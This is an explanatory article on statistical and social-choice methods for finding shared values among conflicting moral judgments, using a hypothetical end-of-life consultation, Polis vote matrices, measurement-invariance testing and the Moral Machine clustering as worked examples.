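# Finding shared values among conflicting moral judgments: clustering, cross-group scoring and social choice

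## What is aggregated, and what counts as a shared value

People who disagree about one moral question usually agree about others, and often about parts of the question that divides them. When many people judge the same moral claims and their judgments conflict, an organization such as a ministry, a charity or a company that writes rules for its software may want to know which claims people on every side accept. The methods for finding these claims come mostly from statistics, which provides ways to group people by how they vote, and from social choice theory, the study of procedures that turn individual votes or judgments into a collective one.

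Such consultations are now common. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) found 293 of them on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements, and its offshoots. He obtained usable data for 271, covering about 8.6 million votes. Governments in Finland, Germany and Taiwan have run them, as has the AI company Anthropic, which used Polis with roughly a thousand US adults to draft a founding document for language models.

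### From votes to groups

Suppose a health ministry asks a hundred people about care at the end of life. They vote on many statements, and four of these matter here:

- P: "Everyone who is dying should have good pain relief, even if taxes must rise to pay for it."
- Q: "A patient of sound mind may refuse any treatment, even when refusing means death."
- R: "A doctor may help a terminally ill adult to die if the adult asks for it."
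- S: "Ending a patient's life is always wrong, even at the patient's own request."

A statement, in this literature, is a short claim that participants accept, reject or pass on; some platforms call it a comment. The votes fill a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, code an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Four of the ministry's hundred participants might look like this:

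| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Participant 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Participant 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Participant 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A pass means that someone saw the statement and declined to take a side, whereas an empty cell means that the person never voted on it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that real matrices are mostly empty, because most people vote on only a small share of the statements. In the ministry's case, everyone votes on all four statements and nobody passes, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

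Participants 1 and 2 vote alike on three statements out of four, and so do participants 3 and 4. No other pair matches on more than two. A method that sorts people by their votes would therefore put 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Each of these sets is an opinion group, which is a set of people grouped by how similarly they vote rather than by traits such as religion or occupation.

A partition is one way of dividing all the participants into groups, and there are usually several ways to partition the same people. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find the groups in a set of votes. For example, *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019) divided written opinions on the contest between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton into two, three and four groups. With three groups, the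 opinions of people who supported neither candidate formed their own group, but with two, they were grouped with those of Clinton supporters. An analyst who then looked for views that "both sides" accept would not be considering the unaligned people separately, and could not tell this from the two-group result.

### What pooling hides

Suppose the ministry's participants divide into a group A of 60 people and a group B of 40, with these rates of agreement:

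| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Pooled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (pain relief) | 75% (45 people) | 75% (30 people) | 75% |
| Q (refusing treatment) | 100% (60 people) | 40% (16 people) | 76% |
| R (help to die) | 90% (54 people) | 5% (2 people) | 56% |
| S (always wrong) | 10% (6 people) | 95% (38 people) | 44% |

Pooled agreement is the share of all participants who accept a statement. It equals the average of the group acceptance rates weighted by group size, so for Q it is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 40% = 76%. Pooling ranks Q first, although 24 of the 40 people in B reject it. P ranks second, with 75% of each group accepting it.

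Someone who holds that each person counts for one can fairly defend ranking Q above P. Q has 24 opponents and P has 25, so Q leaves fewer people unhappy, and it is not obvious why it should matter which groups they belong to. One answer concerns power. Q's opponents all belong to one group and make up most of it, so a body that always followed the pooled figure could override the same minority again and again. *Group Informed Consensus*, from The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, warns of such a "tyranny of the majority".

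The other answer concerns measurement, and it holds even for a reader with no special sympathy for minorities. Pooled agreement with Q depends on how many people from each group took part. If 58 people had been in A and 42 in B, with the same rates of agreement inside each group, Q would have scored 74.8% and fallen behind P, which scores 75% whatever the group sizes. With the sizes reversed, 40 in A and 60 in B, Q would have dropped to 64% and S would have risen from 44% to 61%. Gelauff observes that the organiser of an open consultation effectively decides who hears about it, so turnout is partly the organiser's doing. The pooled ranking is therefore weak evidence of what a population shares, since replacing two participants from A with two from B can change it.

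This is why researchers are interested in cross-group agreement, also called bridging, which is acceptance of a statement by people who otherwise disagree. Polis scores a statement by multiplying the groups' estimated agreement rates, while other methods use the lowest group's rate. P scores higher than Q on both measures.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual judgments into one collective judgment, ranking or set of statements. For a single yes-or-no question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it exactly as a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible combination of votes. Three voters can vote in eight ways, and if each combination may lead to acceptance, rejection or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most are absurd, but with so many alternatives, adding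 up the votes is a choice that needs a reason.

Majority rule adds up the +1s and −1s and accepts a statement if the sum is above zero. In the ministry's case, the sums are +50 for P, +52 for Q, +12 for R and −12 for S, so P, Q and R are majority views. If the ministry must decide today whether to permit assisted dying, and thinks a headcount is the fair way to decide, this is the result it needs. But it would be wrong to say that the public "shares" the view in R, since only two people in B accept it.

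An average is different again, and easier to misread. Suppose the ministry also asks how acceptable assisted dying is on a scale from 0 to 10, and everyone in A answers 9 while everyone in B answers 2. The average is 6.2, which suggests cautious approval, but no participant holds that view. The closest answer is 2.8 points away, and a policy built to fit the average would fit no one's judgment. The average is still arithmetically correct, and it may be useful for tracking change from year to year.

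People have to reach a compromise themselves, and a computation on their votes cannot do it for them. Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, defines a compromise as an outcome that all the parties find acceptable but none considers the best. Her main example is German abortion law, which treats abortion in the first three months as illegal but exempts it from punishment. Liberals put up with a time limit and compulsory counselling, conservatives put up with the loss of an outright ban, and neither side has come to think the other is right. Spang (2017), in *Dealing with Disagreement*, adds that compromise tends to leave the parties with regret, because each helps bring about something it still considers partly wrong.

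A compromise can still appear in a vote matrix if a participant writes it down. "Doctors may help a patient to die only in the last weeks of life, after two independent opinions" might win three quarters of A and three quarters of B, and its figures would then look exactly like P's. But many of those who agreed would mean only that they can live with the rule, and an "agree" vote doesn't distinguish tolerance from conviction. Only a differently worded question removes this ambiguity.

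A shared value is a value that members of every relevant group hold, but this definition leaves open how many members of each group must hold it. If every member must, none of the four statements qualifies, whereas if a majority in each group is enough, only P does. Analysts have to set a threshold or use a score that grades statements without one, and they should report which they chose.

The word "consensus" is used in two senses. For Zanetti and Spang, people reach a consensus when they disagree at first, then change their minds and arrive at a common conviction. A shared value requires no change of mind, because people on both sides held it before the consultation began, possibly without knowing that the others did. Polis's "group-aware consensus" score is meant to identify this existing agreement.

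A shared value may still become the basis of a compromise. Spang, drawing on work by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, describes an "intersection compromise", in which one party holds principles 1, 2 and 3, the other holds 1, 4 and 5, and they agree to act on principle 1 and drop the rest. The ministry would be making this kind of compromise if it funded pain relief and did nothing about assisted dying. Both groups share P, but most of A gives up R, most of B gives up a law enshrining S, and each group may care more about what it lost than about what it kept. So agreement on P does not settle whether acting on P alone is fair.

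### How much an agreement vote reveals

P is a sentence, and a value is something a person cares about, so inferring a shared value from agreement on P requires some caution. People in A might accept P out of compassion, and people in B because they expect that patients whose pain is under control will not ask to die. The political philosopher John Rawls called agreement that all parties can endorse for their own reasons an "overlapping consensus". Researchers cannot tell from a vote matrix whether two groups have this kind of agreement or hold a value in the same way. The difference may not matter to a ministry setting a budget, but it matters a good deal to anyone predicting how the two groups will vote on the next question, because their different reasons will lead them to disagree on some questions.

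People also reach opposite verdicts while holding the same values. Seethaler's *Faultless, Persistent and Deep Moral Disagreement* describes disagreements in which the parties acknowledge a common background of values but weigh them differently. Both of the ministry's groups may care about relieving suffering and protecting life, but split over R because they rank the two differently. Votes to agree or disagree don't record how important a statement is to the participant. Small and colleagues list this among the limits of their platform and propose letting participants mark a statement as important to them.

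Their best-known case shows that finding shared values depends on which statements participants vote on and how those statements are worded. In 2015 facilitators in Taiwan invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public to vote on how the country should regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and the 1,238 who remained in the analysis fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. The groups disagreed over whether Uber drivers were safer and whether the company already faced enough regulation, but both treated safety as a top priority and favoured compulsory liability insurance. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi service could be better. Had participants seen only the first of those claims, the analysis would have recorded the division and missed the common ground. When a search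 finds no shared value, the reason may be that none of the statements expressed one.

### Origins, and the order of the work

These methods combine three older lines of work. The first is the mapping of opinion by political scientists. DW-NOMINATE places American legislators by their recorded votes, and the Inglehart–Welzel map places whole countries by their answers to surveys about values. The second, voting theory, is older. Ramon Llull proposed majority votes between pairs of options in the Middle Ages, Condorcet and Borda argued over rival methods in eighteenth-century France, and in the twentieth century Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions at once. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes how the theory has since been extended from preferences to judgments of all kinds, the form that moral statements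 require. The third is consultation at a distance, which ranges from the Delphi method, which combines the opinions of many experts into one forecast, to the "wiki survey", in which respondents add questions of their own. Polis, begun in 2012, combined the wiki survey with the opinion map.

In outline the work runs as follows:

1. Collect judgments from many people on the same statements, in a form that allows comparison.
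2. Sort the participants into opinion groups by their votes.
3. Test whether the groups are real, or whether another method or another sample would have produced different ones.
4. Score each statement for agreement across the groups.
5. Check that a high score reflects a position people hold and not an average of opposed positions.
6. Choose an aggregation rule, and decide whether to report one result or several.
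7. Use the result, sometimes after drafting new statements and putting them to a further vote.

The steps overlap in practice. Polis regroups participants while votes are still coming in, and the current map of opinion influences which statement each person sees next. The grouping in step 2 therefore affects which judgments step 1 collects.

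## Collecting moral judgments that can be compared

Before anyone votes, the ministry must decide what kind of answer to ask for, whom to invite, which languages to use, and how much participants may see of one another's votes. Statistical methods can correct few of these choices afterwards.

### Forms of judgment

Votes to agree, disagree or pass are quick to cast and easy to compare, but they don't record how strongly people hold their views. A doctor who would resign over R and a retired teacher who leans slightly against it both appear in the matrix as −1.

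A rating scale can tell these two apart. The World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in dozens of countries, asks how justifiable they find acts such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes, from "never" to "always". But a person who picks the middle of the scale may mean "it depends", "I can't decide" or "morality has nothing to do with this". A 2013 survey in the Pew Global Attitudes Project made the last of these a separate answer. According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), respondents in 39 countries could call drinking alcohol, for example, "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" or "not a moral issue". An analyst who then codes "not a moral issue" as zero, halfway between the other two, loses the distinction again.

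If the ministry asked people to rank P, Q, R and S by importance, it would learn which ones they would give up first, and everyone would have to use the same four ranks. But a person who accepts all four statements can give the same ranking as a person who rejects all four, so a ranking can't replace the votes.

Dilemmas give people a whole case to judge. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) uses verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Much earlier research used stark, unfamiliar cases such as the trolley problem (may you sacrifice one person to save five?) in surveys or laboratories, where respondents may adjust their answers to what they think the experimenter believes. The forum avoids both problems. Its weakness for finding shared values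 is that each verdict mixes a general value with the details of one case, such as how a particular guest behaved at a particular wedding. Coding the verdicts also discards some distinctions. Commenters can blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame no one or ask for more information, but for some comparisons Nguyen and colleagues merge "everyone is at fault" with "the poster is at fault".

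Ratings, rankings and verdicts, like votes, don't record people's reasons. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire about whether good consequences are all that matters morally, includes the statement that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. In *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues point out that people may agree with such statements because they have thought through utilitarian premises, or because they have sadistic traits. Only free text or an interview can distinguish these reasons, and people don't always provide free text. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) let participants explain their verdicts on everyday dilemmas and received explanations for 64% of the judgments. A language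 model then sorted the explanations by type of reasoning and scored 0.69 against expert labels, where 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence separately from their verdict, on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain". They left out a midpoint so that people had to lean one way, and in earlier tests annotators had agreed with each other more on a four-point scale than on a five-point one (0.69 against 0.58, where 1 is full agreement). Confidence differs from importance, since someone may be certain that queue-jumping is wrong and hardly care. For the ministry, the best compromise would probably be to collect a vote, an importance rating and an optional line of explanation.

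### Who takes part

An open invitation shows which views exist among people who care enough to take part, and it may bring in statements that the organiser would never have written. To announce that 75% of the public supports P, the ministry needs a random sample, which shows how common each view is.

For finding shared values, missing a group does more damage than misjudging a percentage. Suppose a third group, C, thinks taxes are already too high, and only 20% of its members accept P. If nobody from C takes part, the lowest group rate for P is 75%, and the product of the rates is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. With C present, the lowest rate is 20% and the product is 0.11. A missing group's objections cannot lower either score, and nobody can tell from the vote matrix that the group is missing. Weighting counts each member of a scarce group more heavily, which helps when the group is small in the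 sample but not when it is absent.

Random sampling can also miss small groups. If C makes up 3% of the population, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including no one from C, and on average it will include three members, too few to estimate the group's views reliably. An organiser looking for cross-group agreement therefore has good reason to oversample small groups and to weight their responses back down when reporting pooled figures.

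Exclusions change the sample again. Oshiro and colleagues dropped people who gave careless answers (one item read "I was born on February 30th"), found the materials confusing, had technical problems or did not answer in their native language. These rules are sensible, but after they were applied, 88% of those who completed the German version remained and only 55% of those who completed the Chinese one. People who find a moral questionnaire confusing may think differently from those who don't, so organisers should report the numbers before and after exclusion for every group.

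### Ratings from different cultures

Now suppose the ministry consults in two languages with a seven-point scale, and speakers of one language rate R one point higher on average. They may approve of R more, but R may also be worded more mildly in their language, or they may be more inclined to use high numbers or to agree with any statement.

Translation follows a standard routine. In the project that supplied Oshiro and colleagues' data, one team translated the questionnaire, another independently translated it back into English, and the two teams then resolved the discrepancies. Two non-academic speakers of the language read the result, and the local laboratories proposed final adjustments.

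Researchers can directly measure how people tend to use rating scales. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), a study with no moral content, measures the tendency to agree by each person's average over 36 ratings, and extreme answering by the share of ratings at either end of the scale. It then repeats the analysis on standardised ratings, subtracting each person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If one participant rates four statements 7, 6, 5 and 6 and another rates them 5, 4, 3 and 4, their standardised ratings are identical. That is the right result if the first participant merely favours high numbers, but it removes a moral difference if they approve more of every statement. With moral statements, it is therefore safer to report both the raw and the standardised results.

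The tendency to agree matters most here because it can make values look shared when they are not. A group that says yes to everything accepts whatever the other group accepts. The usual defence is to include oppositely worded statements. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) has annotators answer pairs of opposed items and redo the questionnaire if their answers do not point in different directions. The ministry's statements R and S are nearly such a pair, though someone might accept a doctor's help with suicide and still reject killing by the doctor. The ministry needs both statements to calculate how much yes-saying could affect support for P. Only 10% of group A agrees with S, so at most 6 of its 60 members could agree with everything. In B, only 2 of the 40 members agree with R. Without these possible yes-sayers, 39 of the remaining 54 people in A (72%) and 28 of the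 remaining 38 in B (74%) still agree with P.

Reverse-worded items can fail too. The Moral Vitalism Scale, which measures belief in good and evil as real forces, originally had eight items, three of them reversed. Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, could not get the reversed items to fit one model across cultures and dropped them. Agreement with any of the five remaining items indicates belief, so a student who agrees with everything counts as a strong believer.

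The general test for such problems is measurement invariance, which asks whether a set of questions relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. For each question, the model is

answer = τ + λ × attitude + noise

The loading λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and the intercept τ is the answer expected from a person whose attitude is at zero. Researchers fit the model to all groups at once and tighten it in steps:

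1. Configural invariance: the same questions belong together in every group, but λ and τ may differ.
2. Metric invariance: λ is equal across groups, so researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age.
3. Scalar invariance: τ is equal as well, so they can compare averages.

If τ is 4 in one language and 5 in the other, two populations with the same attitudes will have average scores that differ by one point. At each step, researchers check whether the tighter model fits noticeably worse. Under a common rule, it does if the comparative fit index, which is near 1 for a good model, falls by more than 0.01, or if RMSEA, an error measure, rises by more than 0.015.

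Moral questionnaires seldom reach the third step, scalar invariance. Oshiro and colleagues compared 14 translations with the American English original; six showed configural invariance, five of those also showed metric invariance, and none showed scalar invariance. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested World Values Survey items on morally debatable behaviour with 59,482 people in 44 countries and found that averages were comparable only among the Australasian and North American countries. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, widely used to measure concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity, did worse. Its five-part model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of the field. A 2023 revision with six parts has done better. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance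 Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that only 4% of 929 comparisons between groups in psychology included a test of invariance.

Researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Rudnev and colleagues' scale failed the exact version, with the fit index falling from 0.992 to 0.947 when they required equal loadings and to 0.810 when they also required equal intercepts. A more lenient version, which tolerates small differences and lets some questions vary, supported comparing averages. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, argue that the standard grew out of concern for fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals and rarely suits comparisons of cultures. A reply, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but questions their alternative, which relies on correlating countries' scores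 with outside indices. Bratt (2025) adds that passing the test does not guarantee equivalence and that data that fail it can still be useful.

A consultation should therefore avoid ranking cultures by their average ratings. Asking whether most people in each culture accept a statement is safer, though a shifted intercept can also change whether a group reaches a majority. The test needs several questions about the same attitude, so it cannot be used to check a single statement such as P. For such a statement, the ministry could ask bilingual participants to vote on both versions and compare their answers.

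### Judging before seeing the judgments of others

A shared value is one that people held before the consultation, so the organiser should record their judgments before showing them anyone else's. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests how easily seeing other people's opinions can affect those judgments.

The study used 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, covering 32 topics, and computed two measures from the 54,827 verdicts in the comments. Controversy is how the verdicts divide between "the poster is at fault" and "the poster is not at fault". Group certainty is the share of commenters on each side who sound certain, as classified by a language model. In a preregistered experiment, 2,159 adults fluent in English each judged two dilemmas. They gave a verdict and their confidence, then answered again after seeing the controversy figure, the certainty figures, both or neither. Those who saw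 neither labelled the dilemma's topic instead, and no participant saw arguments for either verdict.

Chen and colleagues call a judgment "weakened" if the person changed the verdict or lost confidence in it, and "strengthened" if the person kept the verdict and gained confidence in it.

| What participants saw | Judgments weakened |
|---|---|
| Neither figure | 5.3% |
| Certainty only | 10.6% |
| Controversy only | 15.9% |
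| Both | 12.1% |

Per thousand judgments, then, showing only the split of opinion would weaken about 106 more than the topic-labelling task would. The displays also strengthened some judgments. Among the 1,924 cases where confidence could rise, it rose in 8.6% of those without a display, about a quarter of those with either figure alone, and 20.9% of those with both.

The effect depended heavily on whether people were in the minority or the majority. When shown only the controversy, people in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time and those in the majority 7.9%. In the fitted model, going from 20% to 60% opposition multiplies the odds of weakening by about six. When shown only certainty, people moved toward the surer side, whether or not they already agreed with it. When controversy was also shown, only the certainty of those who agreed with the participant was still clearly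 linked to less weakening.

The differences between the four conditions are solid evidence of causation because participants were randomly assigned to them. The difference between participants in the minority and those in the majority is weaker evidence, because participants chose their own verdicts and those who chose the unpopular one may differ in other ways. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, in a mostly English-speaking sample.

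Even so, the pattern is a problem when looking for cross-group agreement. People in the minority weaken most, and a cross-group score has to pick up their dissent. A running tally would also let early voters influence later ones, so a hundred agreements would amount to fewer than a hundred independent opinions. Chen and colleagues avoided Reddit's own vote totals partly because such cascades skew them towards the majority verdict.

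Learning what others think is sometimes a good reason to reconsider a judgment, but Chen and colleagues leave open whether the revised judgments were any better. An organiser doesn't have to settle this question. They can record the first judgment, show the information, and record the second judgment separately, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Missing votes

If half of group B passes on a statement, those members may be torn, or the statement may be badly worded. On r/AmItheAsshole, commenters who need more information before judging can use a separate label, INFO. If half of B never saw the statement, the missing votes reflect only which statements the platform showed them. Storing both passes and empty cells as 0 makes the two cases indistinguishable. This also affects the next step, because Polis fills empty cells with estimates before it sorts people into groups.

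A statement's score also depends on who saw it. Suppose a participant adds statement T late in the consultation, and the platform shows it to each member of A with probability 0.3 and to each member of B with probability 0.1. Eighteen people in A see it and 9 agree; four people in B see it and all agree. Of the 22 people who saw T, 13 agree, or 59%. Weighting each person by one divided by their probability of seeing T gives 9/0.3 + 4/0.1 = 70 agreements out of 18/0.3 + 4/0.1 = 100 people, or 70%. Treating everyone who didn't see T as not agreeing gives 13%. Four people in B are far too few to rely on, but nobody could make the correction without knowing the probabilities.

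Showing questions at random is simple, and more complex methods don't always work better. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examined methods that choose each person's next question based on earlier answers. When people's preferences or responses were very unstable or noisy, these methods did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse.

For an outsider to check the result, the organiser should log every display of a statement as well as every vote:

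- a code for the participant, the exact wording and language, the time, and the statement's place in the sequence;
- the probability with which the platform chose that statement for that person;
- the response, with "passed" and "left without answering" as separate entries;
- whatever the participant could see of other people's votes at that moment.

Chen and colleagues' other reason for leaving out Reddit's vote counts was that the site supplies only the total at the time of collection, so anyone who repeated the work later would get different numbers.

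## Sorting people into opinion groups

The ministry could divide its hundred participants by religion, party or region instead of by their votes on the statements, and then ask which statements win a majority in each group. These may differ from the statements it would find using opinion groups.

Suppose 50 of the hundred are religious. Group A contains 15 religious people and 45 others, and group B contains 35 religious people and 5 others. Suppose also that religion makes no further difference to anyone's vote inside A or B. Acceptance of Q, the right to refuse treatment, then looks like this:

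| Group | Accept Q |
|---|---|
| Religious | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Not religious | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Opinion group A | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Opinion group B | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The participants share Q when grouped by religion but not when grouped by opinion, because most of group B rejects it. The 15 religious people in group A all accept Q, which is enough to hide B's objection when people are grouped by religion.

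Clustering methods aim to divide people where they differ most, so agreement across opinion groups is usually a harder test than agreement across given groups. But given groups have practical advantages. People know which ones they belong to, organisations represent them, and a census counts them, so the ministry can tell when one is missing. People don't join opinion groups, and the membership of these groups may change if the ministry asks about something else. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* describes another option, defining groups by their votes on a few hand-picked statements. For example, the ministry could compare everyone who accepts R with everyone who rejects it. Any reader could understand and repeat this comparison, but the analyst would be deciding which dispute matters.

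An analyst can also group people by their opinions first and then look at who is in each group. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* sorted people into three groups by their opinions on rights for robots. The groups differed in age and continent, but not detectably in gender, so a comparison of men with women would have missed the main division.

### Countries as the units: the Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to cluster moral judgments grouped whole countries. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built an online game in which a driverless car's brakes fail and the player chooses who dies. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and estimated nine preferences, such as sparing humans over pets. Each preference is a difference in probability. Across the whole sample, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young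 characters than for old ones.

For the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, they standardised the nine preferences and applied hierarchical clustering. This method starts with every country in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters until one remains. Under Ward's rule, which they used, each merger is the one that adds least to the squared distances between countries and the mean of their cluster. Merging clusters of n₁ and n₂ countries with means m₁ and m₂ adds

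n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × |m₁ − m₂|²

The mergers form a tree, and the analyst chooses where to cut it. Awad and colleagues cut it into three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some places with French ties). The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people who were crossing legally were about equally strong in all three.

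The clusters only partly match known cultural regions. Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine groups of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. They found that 59% of countries belonged to the cultural group most common in their cluster, a far higher share than in 1,000 random assignments, but one cluster grouped Vietnam and Tunisia with the United Kingdom and the United States. The choice of rule for merging clusters was also debatable. Average linkage, which compares clusters by the average distance between their members, separated the countries better than Ward's rule on one standard measure with fewer than ten clusters. Ward's rule did better with more clusters and on another measure.

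Standardising creates a bigger problem for anyone looking for shared values. Countries' preferences for letting the car stay on course ran from about 0 to 0.09, and their preferences for humans over pets from about 0.3 to 0.7. Standardising gives both the same spread, so a small difference on the first can separate two countries as much as a difference about four times as large on the second. The clusters therefore show how countries differ relative to one another, even when they all lean the same way.

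Rescaled scores can hide a preference that countries share. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes its reference values from the project's public website, which rescales each preference so that the weakest country gets 0.00 and the strongest 1.00. Japan scores 0.00 on sparing more lives because its preference was the weakest of any country's. In the original figures, countries' preferences for sparing more lives ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, so even Japan's was strong. A reader who took the zero for indifference would miss one of the most widely shared values in the study.

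Later cross-country research has mostly found a common pattern with differences of degree. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* used three classic trolley dilemmas, including "switch" (divert a runaway boxcar onto one person to save five) and "footbridge" (push someone into its path). According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people in all 42 countries ranked the dilemmas in the same order of acceptability, but accepted sacrifice less often in Eastern countries than in Western ones. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) studied 45 countries, also divided into Eastern, Southern and Western, and found that people in all three clusters object more to a sacrifice that requires personal force. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence was inconclusive on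 whether this objection grows when the harm is intended. These studies do not settle whether three is the right number of clusters.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* surveyed people in the UK and Japan. It found a much stronger preference for pedestrians in Japan and described this as consistent with the Moral Machine. But Awad and colleagues found that preference about equally strong in all three Moral Machine clusters, so the survey supports a claim about Japan, not about the Eastern cluster.

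A country's nine numbers are also averages over its residents. If half a country would always spare the young and half would always spare the old, its average for age would be zero, and the tree would place it among countries where nobody cares about age. The respondents were also self-selected, and most were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* later used the same data to build a moral profile for each of 51,122 individuals who had judged all 13 dilemmas in a session. This avoids averaging over a country, but each profile is noisy because a session contains few dilemmas on each factor, with only two designed to test age, for example.

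### Regions against moral profiles: D3CODE

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared predefined groups with groups found in the data. Each of 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight world regions rated how offensive they found 40 social media comments. They then answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

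Davani and colleagues sorted people by their six questionnaire scores with k-means, which Polis also uses. The analyst picks a number of groups, K, and K starting centres. The algorithm assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. The researchers tried several values of K and chose six because adding more groups improved the fit only slightly.

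They then asked whether members of a group rated comments more similarly to one another than to outsiders. Their measure divides agreement inside the group by agreement with people outside it, so a value above 1 means the group has a perspective of its own. For the eight regions, the values ranged from 1.00 to 1.36, and six were significantly above 1. The exceptions were the Indian cultural sphere (India and Singapore) and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). For the six moral clusters, the values ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, and only one was significantly above 1. The cluster at 0.75 agreed least with the questionnaire's moral statements, and its members agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

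The given groups therefore did better overall, although the most distinctive single group was a moral cluster. The clusters probably did worse partly because Davani and colleagues built them from the questionnaire and not from the ratings they were meant to explain. People with similar moral profiles can still disagree about a particular comment. The clusters may also partly reflect how people use rating scales, since one contains the people who agreed most with all six kinds of statement. Agreement inside the groups was between 0.07 and 0.18, where 1 would be perfect, so neither grouping explains much.

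### How Polis draws its map

Polis sorts people by their votes on the statements at issue. Small and colleagues describe the 2021 procedure, which starts from a matrix of votes coded +1, −1 and 0 and fills each empty cell with the mean vote on that statement. In the ministry's case, the mean vote on R is +0.12, so a member of B who never saw R would count as a weak supporter, even though the average vote on R within B is −0.9.

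Polis then drops everyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because people with few votes would clump in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary".

The next step is principal components analysis. With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The analysis subtracts each statement's mean vote and finds the direction along which the points spread out most, which is the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread. Polis uses these two as the axes of a flat map. A participant's position on each axis is a weighted sum of their centred votes, and the weights show how much each statement contributes.

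In the Uber consultation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and separated Uber's supporters from its opponents. The second captured 6.2%, so the two-axis map left out nearly 72% of the variation. Polis looks for groups on this map rather than in the full set of votes, so it can't find a division that shows up only on a third axis.

Finally, Polis corrects for missing votes by multiplying each participant's position by

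√(C / Cₚ)

where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that participant p voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far from the centre. Without the square root they would move four times as far, which Small and colleagues found too aggressive early in a consultation. They also reported a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as votes cast, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated consultations.

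### Six people by hand

A small case shows what this procedure does to shared values. Three statements, X, Y and Z, split six people three against three, and everyone accepts a fourth, U. (Polis itself would drop all six people for having cast too few votes.)

| | X | Y | Z | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1, 2 and 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Persons 4, 5 and 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Column mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

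Subtracting the means leaves (1, 1, 1, 0) for the first three people and (−1, −1, −1, 0) for the other three. The first component gives X, Y and Z a weight of 1/√3 each and U a weight of zero. This puts the first three people at 3/√3 ≈ 1.73 and the others at −1.73. Deleting U would not change these positions.

The groups therefore depend only on the disputed statements, not on values that everyone shares. Repeating a claim also gives it more weight. If X, Y and Z are three wordings of one claim, together they carry three times the variation of a single statement that splits people just as evenly along an unrelated line, so the first axis follows the repeated claim. Moderators can remove duplicates, but they then help decide what the groups are about. In the Uber consultation, 98 of nearly 200 submitted statements remained after moderation.

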